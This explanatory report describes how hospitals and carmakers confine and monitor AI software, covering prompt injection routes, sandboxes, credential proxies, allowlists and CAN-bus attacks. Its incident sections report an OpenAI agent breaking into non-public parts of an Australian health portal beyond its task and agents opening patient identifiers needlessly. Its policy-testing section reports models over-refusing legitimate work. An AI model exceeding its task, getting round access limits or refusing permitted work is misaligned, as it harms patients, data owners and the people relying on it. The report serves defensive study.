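# Access limits, sandboxing and monitoring for AI software on medical and vehicle networks

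## What AI software runs on hospital and vehicle networks, and what can it reach?

Hospitals and carmakers run artificial intelligence (AI) software on networks that also carry patient records, drug pump settings, and steering and brake commands. The software ranges from programs that mark suspicious spots on an X-ray to systems that drive a car without a human driver. Developers and operators restrict what the software can reach and monitor what it does because it shares a network with machines that can injure people.

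There are four main measures for controlling and monitoring AI software on medical and vehicle networks. An access limit is a rule, enforced from outside the AI software, on which data, machines or functions the software can reach. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts a program's view of files, network and hardware. A runtime check is an independent program that tests each proposed action against a safety condition before the action takes effect. Monitoring means observing a deployed system's traffic, actions or results to detect faults and misuse.

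Access limits, sandboxing and monitoring all depend on knowing the software's intended function, meaning what it is supposed to do, for whom and under which conditions. Medical law calls this "intended use". A page or two may be enough to describe the function of a program that measures a tumour on a scan, but nobody can completely describe that of a program that helps a doctor with whatever the next patient needs.

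### Four kinds of software

Most of the medical AI that regulators have reviewed consists of a fixed model inside a device. The model takes in an image or a signal and produces a measurement, a label or a warning. It does not keep learning in the hospital and changes only when the manufacturer ships an update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found the same concentration in specialties that work with images. An image-reading program needs little access beyond receiving scans and returning results. Its errors usually affect patients through a doctor who trusts the result.

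A model in a control loop acts on the body directly. The familiar case is automated insulin dosing: a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software forecasts where the level is heading and works out a dose, a pump delivers it, and the next readings show the effect. Nobody approves each adjustment. (Some of these controllers use hand-written equations rather than a trained model, but the question of access is the same.)

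An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as querying records or sending messages. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in an environment with the same standard interface that commercial records systems use. Through it, the agents could search a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, clinical notes and current medication. They could also create medication orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the 100 tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% when it had to succeed on all three of three attempts. These scores date from May 2026 and will go out of date quickly, unlike the list of permitted actions.

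Products on sale are designed more cautiously. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its clinical agent listens during appointments and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions. A physician then reviews and approves the drafts, according to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hospital executives quoted in *Health systems scale AI agents* (Becker's Hospital Review) said that most of their agents do administrative work, such as sorting IT tickets and rescheduling appointments, and Mass General Brigham's digital chief said that it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. But use is spreading. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was conducted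 for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the results.

The FDA's count of 1,450 apparently includes none of these agents. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device built on generative AI. US law also excludes software that serves as a patient record or supports hospital administration from the definition of a device.

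The counterpart in vehicles is the automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, without a human. It takes in data from cameras and other sensors and continuously sends steering, braking and power commands.

Dashboard voice assistants are a less serious case, but they can still do harm. *DriveSafe* (2026), a classification of the risks of such assistants, lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the companies that have introduced language-model assistants or are working on them. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 202 test scenarios in which the assistant has access to different sets of vehicle functions, including climate control, navigation, door locks and driver assistance. The assistant should simply carry out a driver's request to set the temperature. It should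 ask for confirmation if a passenger in a parked car wants all the doors unlocked, and if the driver wants lane assist off at highway speed, it should leave the driver to do that manually.

### The two networks

A hospital network connects a records system, servers that manage devices, the bedside devices themselves, and outside suppliers. O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a laboratory version for the US standards institute NIST, with infusion pumps from five manufacturers, and describe it in *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations*. Infusion pumps deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body at a set rate. The design uses network segmentation, which means dividing the network into zones and allowing only expressly approved traffic between them. The records and pharmacy systems share one zone, the pump servers are in another, and the pumps have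 their own zone and wireless network. Outside suppliers connect through a separate zone to repair and update their equipment.

Every connection between a pump and the records system or the supplier passes through the pump server, which also sends each pump software updates and its drug library, the list of drugs with their dosing limits. Some pumps also offer auto-programming, which means the pump receives the prescription over the network and writes the treatment back into the patient's record. A nurse normally still confirms the settings at the bedside, but a wrong order in the record can now reach the pump without anyone retyping it, so an agent's permission to create medication orders matters more than it would have when pumps weren't networked.

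A car's network has a similar layout on a smaller scale. Small computers called electronic control units run functions such as braking, steering and the door locks. According to the survey *Smart Car Privacy* (Deshmukh, 2025), most of these units exchange messages over a shared line called the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), which became an international standard in 1993. A car may have several such buses, so that the engine and transmission do not share a line with the radio. A central gateway connects the parts of the network and controls which messages pass between them. A telematics unit provides the cellular link for services such as emergency calls, stolen-car tracking and remote engine start. The survey is dated in places (its list of cellular standards stops at 4G), and layouts differ from model to model, but most modern cars have these parts.

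Where AI software sits on the network determines much of what it can do. A voice assistant normally runs on the entertainment side and has to go through other components to lock a door. An automated driving system needs a direct route to the steering and brakes.

### Three ways for things to go wrong

Staff can program many pump models remotely over the hospital's wireless network, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that an intruder on that network could change a dose. AI agents add another route, prompt injection, which doesn't require a conventional break-in. An attacker places text in material that a language model reads, such as a referral letter or an email, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Security experts told Bettelheim that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over a physician's agent and have it look up sensitive information across clinical systems.

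The software may also be wrong without any interference. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 50 tasks in a simulated records system, with no attacker involved, and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a setting that permits random variation, the larger model placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of these, the orders differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance for the laboratory to measure, and in 26 the model placed an order on some runs but not others. At a nearly deterministic setting, the doses and codes agreed, but 11 of 21 tasks still produced orders that differed in some way, often in where the model sent them. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers claim only that such variation exists, not that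 its rates hold elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is that the software does something nobody authorised, without any attack. In 2024 Otter's transcription program joined an online meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital. Bettelheim recounts that it transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. In the commentary *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, Brinsa (2026) adds that the program joined through the personal calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. The program worked as intended, and every account involved was valid. Similar incidents could easily happen again, since 72% of respondents in the Imprivata survey reported AI tools or agents deployed without formal IT approval.

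These categories can overlap. Bettelheim also cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that got into non-public parts of a government network while researching health spending in Australia this summer. This was both an intrusion into the network and an action that nobody had requested.

### What each measure can and cannot stop

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, illustrates access limits with a diagnostic agent that has read-only access to health records. An attacker who hijacks the agent through prompt injection still cannot use it to issue a prescription, because it has no means of writing one. Read-only access does not prevent the agent from misreading a laboratory result. It also would not have helped in Ontario, where the program did its damage by listening and sending an email, without changing any record.

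Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its present task needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to an agent that summarises one patient's cardiology history. The agent should be able to reach only that patient's relevant records, even though the usual connection to a records system gives access to far more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites OpenAI guidance that agents should be barred from some actions and should need a person's explicit approval each time for others. It also points out that developers cannot enforce all of these limits alone, because whoever installs an agent sets many of its permissions.

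CSIRO's *RAI Sandbox* gives the example of running an unverified visual perception component in a sandbox, so that the rest of the system keeps working if the component crashes or misbehaves. This works well for testing. But once a carmaker wants the car to brake for what the component detects, the component's output, including any false detections, has to leave the sandbox. The sandbox can still keep an intruder who has taken over the component from reaching other files and machines.

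Runtime checks apply to single actions, whatever caused them. In the scenarios of Afroze and colleagues, unlocking the doors is acceptable in a parked car but dangerous at highway speed. The three strongest models they tested wrongly approved immediate execution in two or three of the 161 scenarios that called for something else. A separate program that reads the car's speed and blocks the unlock command above a few kilometres an hour would prevent unlocking at highway speed every time, even if an attacker had hijacked the assistant. It would not block a stranger's request to unlock a parked car unless it also checked who was asking.

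Monitoring detects what the other measures let through, usually afterwards. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave agents clinical questions that did not require knowing who the patient was, and planted traceable strings among the identifiers in synthetic records. Under the strictest written policy, three of the five models still opened identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those cases, no identifier appeared in the answer. All of these undisclosed cases occurred when the user had overridden the policy or claimed an approval without proof. A supervisor who read only the answers would miss this access, but a log of which records the agent opened would show it if the task was also recorded.

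### Why the access cannot simply be removed

Engineers can remove access only where the intended function does not need it, and the systems people most want tend to need the dangerous functions. The image reader does not need to reach a drug pump, so that access is easy to remove. The insulin controller does need its pump, and without it could only display glucose readings. An automated driving system likewise needs the brakes, and an agent that can read but not write saves a doctor much less work than one that can place orders.

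Tighter rules can make AI software skip or refuse necessary work, even where some of its access is unnecessary. Under the second-strictest policy tested by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 never opened an identifier without need, but it also skipped 15.4% of the lookups that its tasks required. In a more extreme case, a small model that Afroze and colleagues tested with only general safety advice approved no command wrongly but refused all 41 commands that it should have carried out.

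In a car, refusal is often tolerable. The driver can set the temperature by hand, and an automated driving system can often slow down and stop when it meets something it cannot handle. Stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane can be dangerous, but a car stopped at the roadside is reasonably safe, and designers can plan for the car to get there.

Many patients have no such state. A person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours of an insulin pump stopping, and an intensive care patient whose blood pressure depends on a drip may have only minutes. Cutting the network connection can also cause harm. According to ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical devices, losing the wireless network that pumps depend on could disrupt care whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary fault, as TechNation reported. Blocking anything doubtful is therefore a poor starting rule for a drug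 pump, though it is workable for a door lock. A hospital has to decide in advance, for each drug and each kind of patient, whether a pump should stop, hold its last rate or call a nurse when a check fails.

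## How can a hospital limit what its devices and AI agents reach?

A hospital limits its devices and AI agents mainly by controlling the network, passwords and records around them. It often has no other choice, because the manufacturer decides which software runs inside a patient monitor, and nobody can fully predict what a language model will do with the text it reads. Devices are easier to limit than AI agents because each device does only a few things.

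### Devices that nobody can patch

Many medical devices run software with known security holes. Changing the software can mean certifying the device again, so the holes may stay open for as long as the hospital uses it. In Help Net Security's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven recommends putting the device in its own network zone and allowing only the connections it needs. He also recommends giving the supplier remote access only when necessary and for a limited time, and recording every session. Staff can block the USB ports. They should also watch the device's traffic without sending it test messages, which can crash fragile equipment.

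Older devices suit this treatment. They typically exchange messages with a small, fixed set of machines, so the list of permitted connections is short. For one infusion pump in the network that O'Brien and colleagues built, a rule might look like this (the details are only an illustration):

- The pump may open an encrypted connection to the pump server, and the server may send back settings, drug libraries and software updates.
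- The pump may ask the hospital's time server for the time.
- The firewall, which filters traffic between zones, drops everything else, including traffic to the internet, the records system and ward computers.

Under this rule, an intruder on a ward computer cannot contact the pump. But pumps in the same zone can still reach one another unless the wireless network also blocks traffic between them. The pump server can also still send a wrong dose setting, because the rule must allow that connection for pumps that take their settings over the network.

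Hospitals are less strict with people because they can't make a doctor wait while a patient is dying. Preuveneers contrasts hospitals with banks, which make customers confirm their identity and wait before raising a transfer limit. Ward computers stay logged in for a whole shift, and clinicians have "break-glass" access, so in an emergency they can open a record that the system would normally refuse. Someone reviews the access later, an approach Preuveneers sums up as "allow first, audit afterwards".

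Break-glass access lets staff override a limit in an emergency and has the override reviewed afterwards, so it deters misuse but doesn't block it. A doctor who expects a review will probably not open a neighbour's record out of curiosity. The review won't deter an attacker who has taken over the doctor's account, and the attacker will have read the record by the time anyone checks. An AI agent that runs under a doctor's account may also be able to use the override, although it can't reliably tell a real emergency from a claimed one. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, models opened identifiers needlessly for users who claimed an approval without proof. A hospital could allow only people to use the override, so that an agent that needs a blocked record has to ask a clinician to open it.

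### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (30 January 2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports that three versions of the monitor's built-in software contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university, not to a medical manufacturer or a hospital. A hidden function connected to that address, copied any files it found there over the monitor's own files, and kept no record of the changes. CISA thought it very unlikely that this was an ordinary update mechanism, because the function did not check that the files were genuine or keep track of versions.

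CISA also tested what the monitor sent out by building a simulated network, making up a patient and attaching a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and a heart monitor. As soon as the CMS8000 started up, it connected to the simulated address and began streaming the patient's data through a channel normally reserved for printers. CISA saw the monitor try to contact the real address but did not observe any communication with it. Neither CISA nor the FDA knew of any attack or injury.

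Turning off the network in the monitor's settings did not keep it offline, because the hidden function turned the network back on before connecting. In December 2024 Contec sent CISA a corrected version that no longer enabled the network port at start-up, but the hidden function was still there and still enabled the port itself. A limit inside the device works only if the device's other software does not override it, while a firewall elsewhere on the network does not depend on the monitor.

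CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* advises hospitals to take the monitors off their networks or, if they can't, to block the addresses involved. It also recommends putting all connected medical devices on a separate section of the network with few privileges. Blocking an address works only after somebody has discovered it. An allowlist that let the monitor reach only the hospital's central monitoring station would probably have stopped the connection before anyone knew about it.

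The security company Claroty considers this an insecure design rather than a hidden backdoor. Its researchers found the address in Contec's operator manual, which lists it as the one organisations should use for their central management system. Claroty may well be right about Contec's intentions, but the danger is much the same either way, since whoever controls the address can replace the monitor's software. The manual also complicates the case for an allowlist, because a hospital that copied the address into its list of permitted connections would have let the traffic through, unless its rule also kept that traffic inside the building.

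In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA told hospitals to use the monitors only at the bedside, with the cable unplugged and wireless turned off, so patients whose care relied on remote monitoring needed a different monitor. The FDA had authorised only a wired version but knew that some units on the market had wireless, so unplugging the cable was not always enough. Contec's July 2025 patch solved the problem by removing networking altogether.

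### Confining an AI agent

An AI agent needs more connections than a patient monitor, and the ones it needs change with the task. It also reads text written by strangers, so a hospital should assume that an attacker will eventually hijack one of its agents through prompt injection, and should ensure that a hijacked agent can do little. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, proposes four layers of protection for agents at a healthcare technology company: a sandbox, a credential proxy, an outbound allowlist and labels on untrusted text. None of these limits which records an agent can open, so a hospital needs to limit that too.

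The sandbox intercepts system calls. A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. Maiti's design uses gVisor, a Google tool that places a substitute kernel between the agent and the real one and filters these calls. If an attacker gets the agent to run a destructive command, the sandbox should keep the damage from reaching other agents or the host machine. According to Maiti, the sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from the language model. Reading files takes about 20% to 40% longer.

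In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a lighter sandbox that they built. It adds about 5 milliseconds at start-up on their workstation, compared with roughly 300 for Docker, the usual packaged environment for running software. The kernel enforces rules fixed in advance, such as which folders the agent may read. A separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the agent is doing at that moment. When the agent tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the agent cannot swap in another address after the check. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. Intercepting system calls, the agent's requests to the kernel, also does not protect data that the agent is supposed to have.

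A sandboxed agent still needs passwords and access keys for the services it uses, and an attacker who takes over the agent can steal them. A credential proxy is a small separate program that holds the keys. The agent sends it requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The proxy can also limit how often the agent calls a service and how much data it sends. An attacker who takes over the agent never sees the key and cannot use it from another computer. They can still send requests through the proxy, with the key's permissions, for as long as they control the agent, so each key should allow as little access as possible and expire quickly. Sean Kelly of Imprivata told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that allow an agent to do only one task for a specified time.

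An outbound allowlist limits where an agent can send data. In Maiti's design, an agent for operations work can reach only the language model and the messaging services Slack and Telegram, and the network blocks and logs every other connection. If a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to post a patient's history to a stranger's website, the connection fails even if the model follows the instruction. Keeping the list up to date takes some work because large web services often change their IP addresses.

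The allowlist is weak wherever it includes a service that outsiders can also use. A hijacked operations agent could send the same history to the attacker's Telegram account. Wang and Zheng describe the same problem with web services, where an attacker's page can be hosted at a permitted address. They recommend rules that also cover the kind of request and the exact page. Their sandbox can apply such rules to encrypted traffic only by decrypting it first, which requires the software inside to trust the sandbox's own security certificate.

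### Narrowing access to records

The limit on records is probably the most important one for a hospital, since many attackers want patient data and honest mistakes can expose it. The hospital has to apply this limit before the agent retrieves anything. Once a record is in the text the model is working on, a later instruction can make the model reveal it, and the hospital can only try to block it in the output. Maiti recognises the danger of letting an agent query a whole database and names some remedies, such as restricting which rows and columns it can see, but does not build them into the four layers.

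*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that authority should shrink each time it is passed on. Suppose a cardiologist who may open the records of 300 patients asks an agent to summarise the history of one. The agent receives permission to read that patient's cardiology notes for ten minutes. If it asks a second agent to look something up, it can pass on part of that permission but cannot add to it. The system sets the second agent's permissions from the whole chain of delegation, so that agent cannot use the cardiologist's access to the other 299 patients.

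Permission can also depend on what the agent has already done. An agent that has read confidential notes could lose the right to send messages outside the hospital for the rest of the session. This rule is meant to catch leaks made up of steps that are each harmless alone. The evidence so far comes from a trial version of the rule-checking program, without live agents, so it gives little indication of how often such rules would interfere with a doctor's work.

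Agents that learn from past cases make it harder to keep patients' data separate. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of clinical agents whose memory uses access controls to keep each session's data separate. The system also retrains its model on patient information and treatment decisions from finished cases, with about 40,000 examples in use at a time. Access controls on memory cannot separate patients' data inside a model that has learned from all of it, so privacy in retraining depends on how well the system removes identifying details first.

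### Why labelling untrusted text is weaker

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. The doctor's request, the hospital's rules and a letter from an unknown sender arrive together, and nothing in the model's construction forces it to treat the letter purely as information. Labelling is meant to help the model distinguish instructions from information. In Maiti's design, the software around the agent adds a header to each message with the sender's identity, the channel and the time. It also marks display names, forwarded messages and the output of tools as untrusted. Under written rules, the model must not take instructions from marked text and must ask the user when in doubt.

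The header makes impersonation harder. Maiti builds on a study by Shapira and colleagues, who spent two weeks attacking agents in a live laboratory. In one case, an outsider took over an agent by changing a display name to match the owner's. A header that the sender cannot write is a better guide to who sent a message than a display name. But the model still has to follow the header and the rules, and a cleverly written letter may cause it to ignore them. The sandbox, the proxy and the allowlist don't depend on the model following rules. Maiti acknowledges this weakness and calls the labelling layer the most brittle of the four.

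Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found that all four of the popular agents they examined had the same underlying weakness of putting trusted and untrusted text into the same context. The four included one agent designed for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. Operating systems avoid the equivalent mistake by keeping the memory of different programs separate. Pirch and colleagues also point out that written security instructions are only suggestions to the model, and that later text can override them. Maiti notes that agents built on OpenClaw, the framework behind the company's fleet, can edit their own instruction files, so the instructions themselves may also change.

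For some tasks, a hospital can isolate untrusted text without relying on the model to do it. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting the work into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access. With a referral, one stage could read the letter and fill in a form with fixed fields for the specialty and the urgency, and another could book the appointment from the form. A malicious letter might still make the case look urgent when it isn't, but it could not cause the patient's history to be sent to anyone. Tasks such as answering the letter are harder to split, because the agent needs the letter, the patient's record and a way to reply.

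### How strong is Maiti's evidence?

Maiti, vice president of trust at Commure, reports on nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The evidence comes from the company itself. On 11 March 2026, an audit agent checked the nine machines running the agents and found four high-severity problems across three of them. One machine had 12 access keys in a start-up file. Two had configuration files for storing credentials that any program on the machine could read. The fourth problem was an exposed key for the cloud service that runs the language model. The company fixed all four the same day, but less severe problems with stored passwords remained on two of the machines.

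These findings are useful but fairly ordinary, since a simple script can search files for keys and check who can read them. Giving the job to Tony, an AI agent, creates a new risk because Tony can log in to every machine in the fleet. Maiti acknowledges that this access makes Tony the most valuable target. The company restricts Tony's account and keeps a log that Tony cannot alter or delete. The log would help investigators after an attack, but it would not stop a hijacked Tony from changing the other machines. Maiti suggests replacing Tony with a scanner that is not an agent, or separating permission to scan from permission to make repairs.

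The paper's larger claims are weaker. The abstract presents the four-layer design as "developed and deployed", but a later section calls it the company's current migration target. Maiti's own comparison shows how much was still missing from the latest version of the machines' standard software:

| Layer | In place on 9 March 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
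| Passwords and keys | Files with restricted permissions | Credential proxy |
| Outbound traffic | Filtering by website name | Allowlist for each agent |
| Labelling | Written rules for the model | Headers, labels and rules |

The company had only part of one of the four layers, the one Maiti considers the most brittle. It is also unclear how long the hardening took. Maiti says 90 days, but the three dated versions run from 3 February to 9 March 2026, about five weeks. Even the end of March, the month of publication, is only eight weeks after the earliest version. Maiti also gives figures for the delay that gVisor adds but does not explain how they were measured.

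Maiti compares the design's defences with the eleven case studies by Shapira and colleagues, claiming in the abstract that it covers all eleven but in the conclusion that it covers nine. The detailed table lists a direct defence for eight cases and a partial defence for one, an attack that uses guilt to push an agent into harming itself. Of the other two cases, one concerns the company that provides the model, and the other involves agents helping each other with a technical problem, which is not an attack.

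The bigger problem is that Maiti reports no attempt to run these attacks against the design. The paper only argues that its defences match the attacks, and the argument is not always convincing. In one case, an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone not entitled to see them. Maiti lists the allowlist and the labels as the defences against this. But if the request comes through a permitted messaging service, the agent can reply through the same service, and only the labels could prevent the disclosure. Limiting which emails the agent can open would be a better defence. The example allowlists also don't include a patient records system, so the study offers little evidence about agents that do clinical work.

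### What AgentBound blocked

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, tested their access limits against attacks, though not in a hospital. They studied programs that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. These connectors often run with all the rights of the user who starts them. AgentBound requires each connector to declare the access it needs, much as a phone app must for the camera. The user then approves the details, such as one folder or one website, and a sandbox blocks everything else.

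Among 296 popular connectors, 83% needed outgoing network access, 80% read the system settings in which keys are often stored, and 74% read files. The researchers used language models to write the declarations from the source code, and report an accuracy of 80.9%. They sent 96 declarations to the developers for review, but 74% got no reply. The paper's percentages imply that the accuracy figure rests on only 21 reviewed declarations, 17 accepted and 4 rejected. In a second, more reassuring check, two of the researchers wrote declarations by hand for 48 connectors, and 787 of the 816 individual entries matched the models' versions. Most of the mismatches were permissions that the models had left out, which would stop a tool from working but would not give it too much access.

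The sandbox blocked nine attacks, all of which tried to reach something outside the permitted limits. In one of them, a connector for Google Maps secretly sent its requests to an attacker's server. The researchers also wrote a malicious connector that stole a login key when it ran without restrictions. When they blocked its network access, it could still read the key but not send it anywhere. When they also restricted its file access, it could not read the key. The sandbox added an average delay of less than a millisecond per operation, plus up to about 400 milliseconds when a connector started.

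AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within its access limits. In one attack, a connector meant to tell the time contained a hidden instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different connector. The payment still went to the usual service and only the recipient changed, so the sandbox did not block it. The medical equivalent would be an order with the wrong dose or patient, sent to the usual pharmacy system. Access limits can make such an order less likely by keeping text from untrusted sources away from the agent, but they cannot detect one that is sent.

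### Two incidents and the layers that would have helped

These layers mostly protect against agents that the hospital itself runs. The note-taking program in the 2024 Ontario meeting belonged to an outside supplier and joined through the calendar of a physician who had left. A sandbox or credential proxy at the hospital would not have stopped it. The program's email presumably came from the supplier's computers, where the hospital's outbound allowlist does not apply. Limiting access before the program received any patient data would have helped. For a meeting, this means keeping the invitation list current and having the host admit each participant by name.

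Hospitals may have many AI tools and agents that they don't know about, judging by the Imprivata survey, in which 72% of respondents reported unapproved ones. The figure comes from a vendor and is the share of respondents who reported the problem, not the share of agents that lack approval. According to Bettelheim, 88% of respondents also expected agents to work with at least some autonomy.

The Australian incident happened in June 2026. According to *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden*, in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health, someone had asked the OpenAI agent to find out how much the government spends on medicines. When ordinary searches failed, the agent found another way into the system behind the public Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved internal files, login details, technical information and aggregate statistics, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had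 acted outside its task. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, examined agents' activity between March and September 2026 and found attempts to break into several other public sources of data.

A sandbox that protected only the agent's own machine would not have prevented this, because the agent got in over the network. An allowlist of websites would have stopped it only if it left out the portal, which was an obvious place to look for the answer. Rules for individual pages and types of request, like those in *Sandlock*, could have kept the agent to the public part of the site. But somebody would have had to write those rules in advance, which is impractical for an agent that searches the whole web.

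Services Australia, which runs the portal, was better placed to limit the damage. It could have kept non-public files and login details separate from the system that serves the public. According to the Australian government, the portal at least had no connection to Medicare claims, payments or individual patient data. The investigation continues, but so far there is no indication that the agent reached anyone's personal health information.

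## How do carmakers keep connected software away from steering and brakes?

Carmakers put several barriers between connected software, such as a voice assistant, and the control units that steer and brake. Gateways filter messages between parts of the network, virtual machines separate programs that share a chip, and cryptographic checks help a control unit reject forged messages and altered software. Carmakers have an advantage over hospitals because they choose the components and can work out at the design stage which messages each one needs to send. Their main difficulty is that cars still rely on a type of internal network designed before cars had outside connections.

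### Why the CAN bus is a problem

Bosch released the CAN bus in 1986, partly to reduce wiring. Every control unit on the shared wires receives every message. A message starts with an identifier that indicates its type, such as wheel speed, but the basic protocol has no way to identify or verify the sender. Normally only one unit sends messages with a given identifier. But an attacker who takes over the entertainment unit on the same bus can use it to send false wheel speeds, and the units that receive them can't distinguish them from real ones.

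An attacker can also stop other units from communicating. When two units start sending at the same time, each compares what it sends with what is on the wires. A 0 overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and waits. Messages with lower identifiers therefore go first, which is useful for urgent messages. But a hijacked unit that keeps sending the lowest identifier can make every other unit wait. It can also cause collisions with another unit's messages. Each failed transmission adds 8 to that unit's error counter, and the unit stops communicating once the counter passes 255.

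Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN bus attacks and defences. Of the 107 papers that proposed defences, 88 dealt mainly with forged or altered messages and only 5 with keeping the bus available. A car can end an attack that blocks the bus by forcing the attacking unit off it, but this isn't safe if the attacker has taken over the brake unit.

The danger became widely known in 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of functions in an unmodified Jeep over the mobile phone network. The manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *CAN Disabler* (Kurachi, Pyun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers reprogrammed a control unit that had a phone connection and used it to send forged CAN messages. The separation failed at that unit, which linked the car's internal network to the outside world. Once the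 researchers controlled its software, there were too few safeguards to keep them out of the rest of the car.

### Filtering at the gateway

A gateway between two buses works much like the firewall around a hospital's infusion pumps. It checks each message's identifier and the bus it arrived on, then either copies the message to the other bus or drops it. For example, an entertainment system that raises the volume as the car speeds up needs the wheel speed, so the gateway copies that message across. The entertainment system never needs to send a steering command, so the gateway has no rule for copying one and drops any that the system sends.

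Diagnostic messages need stricter rules. Workshops use them to read a control unit's memory, replace its software or switch off some of its functions, and researchers have used them to disable brakes and power steering. A gateway could accept such messages only from the diagnostic port, only while the car is parked, and only after authenticating the workshop's tool.

A gateway can identify which bus a message came from, but not which unit sent it. It also can't filter messages that stay on one bus. Serag and colleagues mention that a thief can reach the wiring behind a bumper or headlight, and a device attached to the right bus there doesn't need to get past the gateway.

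These barriers were tested again in 2025, when the security company PCA Cyber Security disclosed PerfektBlue, a set of four flaws in Bluetooth software that several carmakers use. According to heise's *PerfektBlue*, PCA confirmed that an attacker could run their own code on entertainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. The victim first had to accept a Bluetooth pairing request, and Volkswagen estimated that the attacker would have to be within five to seven metres. SecurityWeek's *Millions of Cars Exposed to Remote Hacking via PerfektBlue Attack* adds that an attacker could then track the vehicle.

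The Bluetooth barrier clearly failed. Volkswagen said the attacker couldn't interfere with steering, brakes, the engine or driver assistance, because these are on a different control unit with its own protection. heise called this claim questionable, since earlier attacks often began in the entertainment system and continued over the CAN bus. PCA's tests on the entertainment systems don't show that the barrier to the brakes failed, but the claim that it held comes from Volkswagen.

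### Zones around a central computer

Newer designs replace many separate control units with a few powerful computers. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes how these designs group components into zones by their location in the car. A typical car has three to five zones and two or three central computers, according to *zk-ScalHard* (2026). Fast Ethernet cables connect the central computers to a controller in each zone, while CAN and other older buses connect each controller to nearby units.

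Unlike the security zones in a hospital network, these zones group parts only by their position in the car. A front-left zone might contain a headlight, a door lock and a wheel sensor. The carmaker therefore has to separate critical from non-critical functions in the network's settings. One method is to use virtual networks, or VLANs, which share the same cables while the switches keep their traffic apart. The assistant's virtual network could include the climate control but not the brakes.

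*Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) argues that carmakers can get strong segmentation from fixed rules set at the design stage, without extra equipment to make decisions while the car is running. Carmakers need a credible cybersecurity design anyway, because UN regulations require a certified cybersecurity management system. Fixed rules suit functions that don't change, such as reading a wheel sensor. They are less convenient when a software update adds a function with new connections, because the carmaker must then revise the rules too.

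Ethernet alone doesn't solve the problems of CAN. Serag and colleagues studied the standards for two newer versions of CAN and for a kind of Ethernet in which several units share one cable. On all three, every unit can still receive every message, and most of CAN's weaknesses probably carry over, though the researchers did not try the attacks on these networks. Ethernet with switches can send a message only to the units that need it, but the researchers expect the cost and weight of the extra wiring to restrict it to essential links.

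### Programs that share one chip

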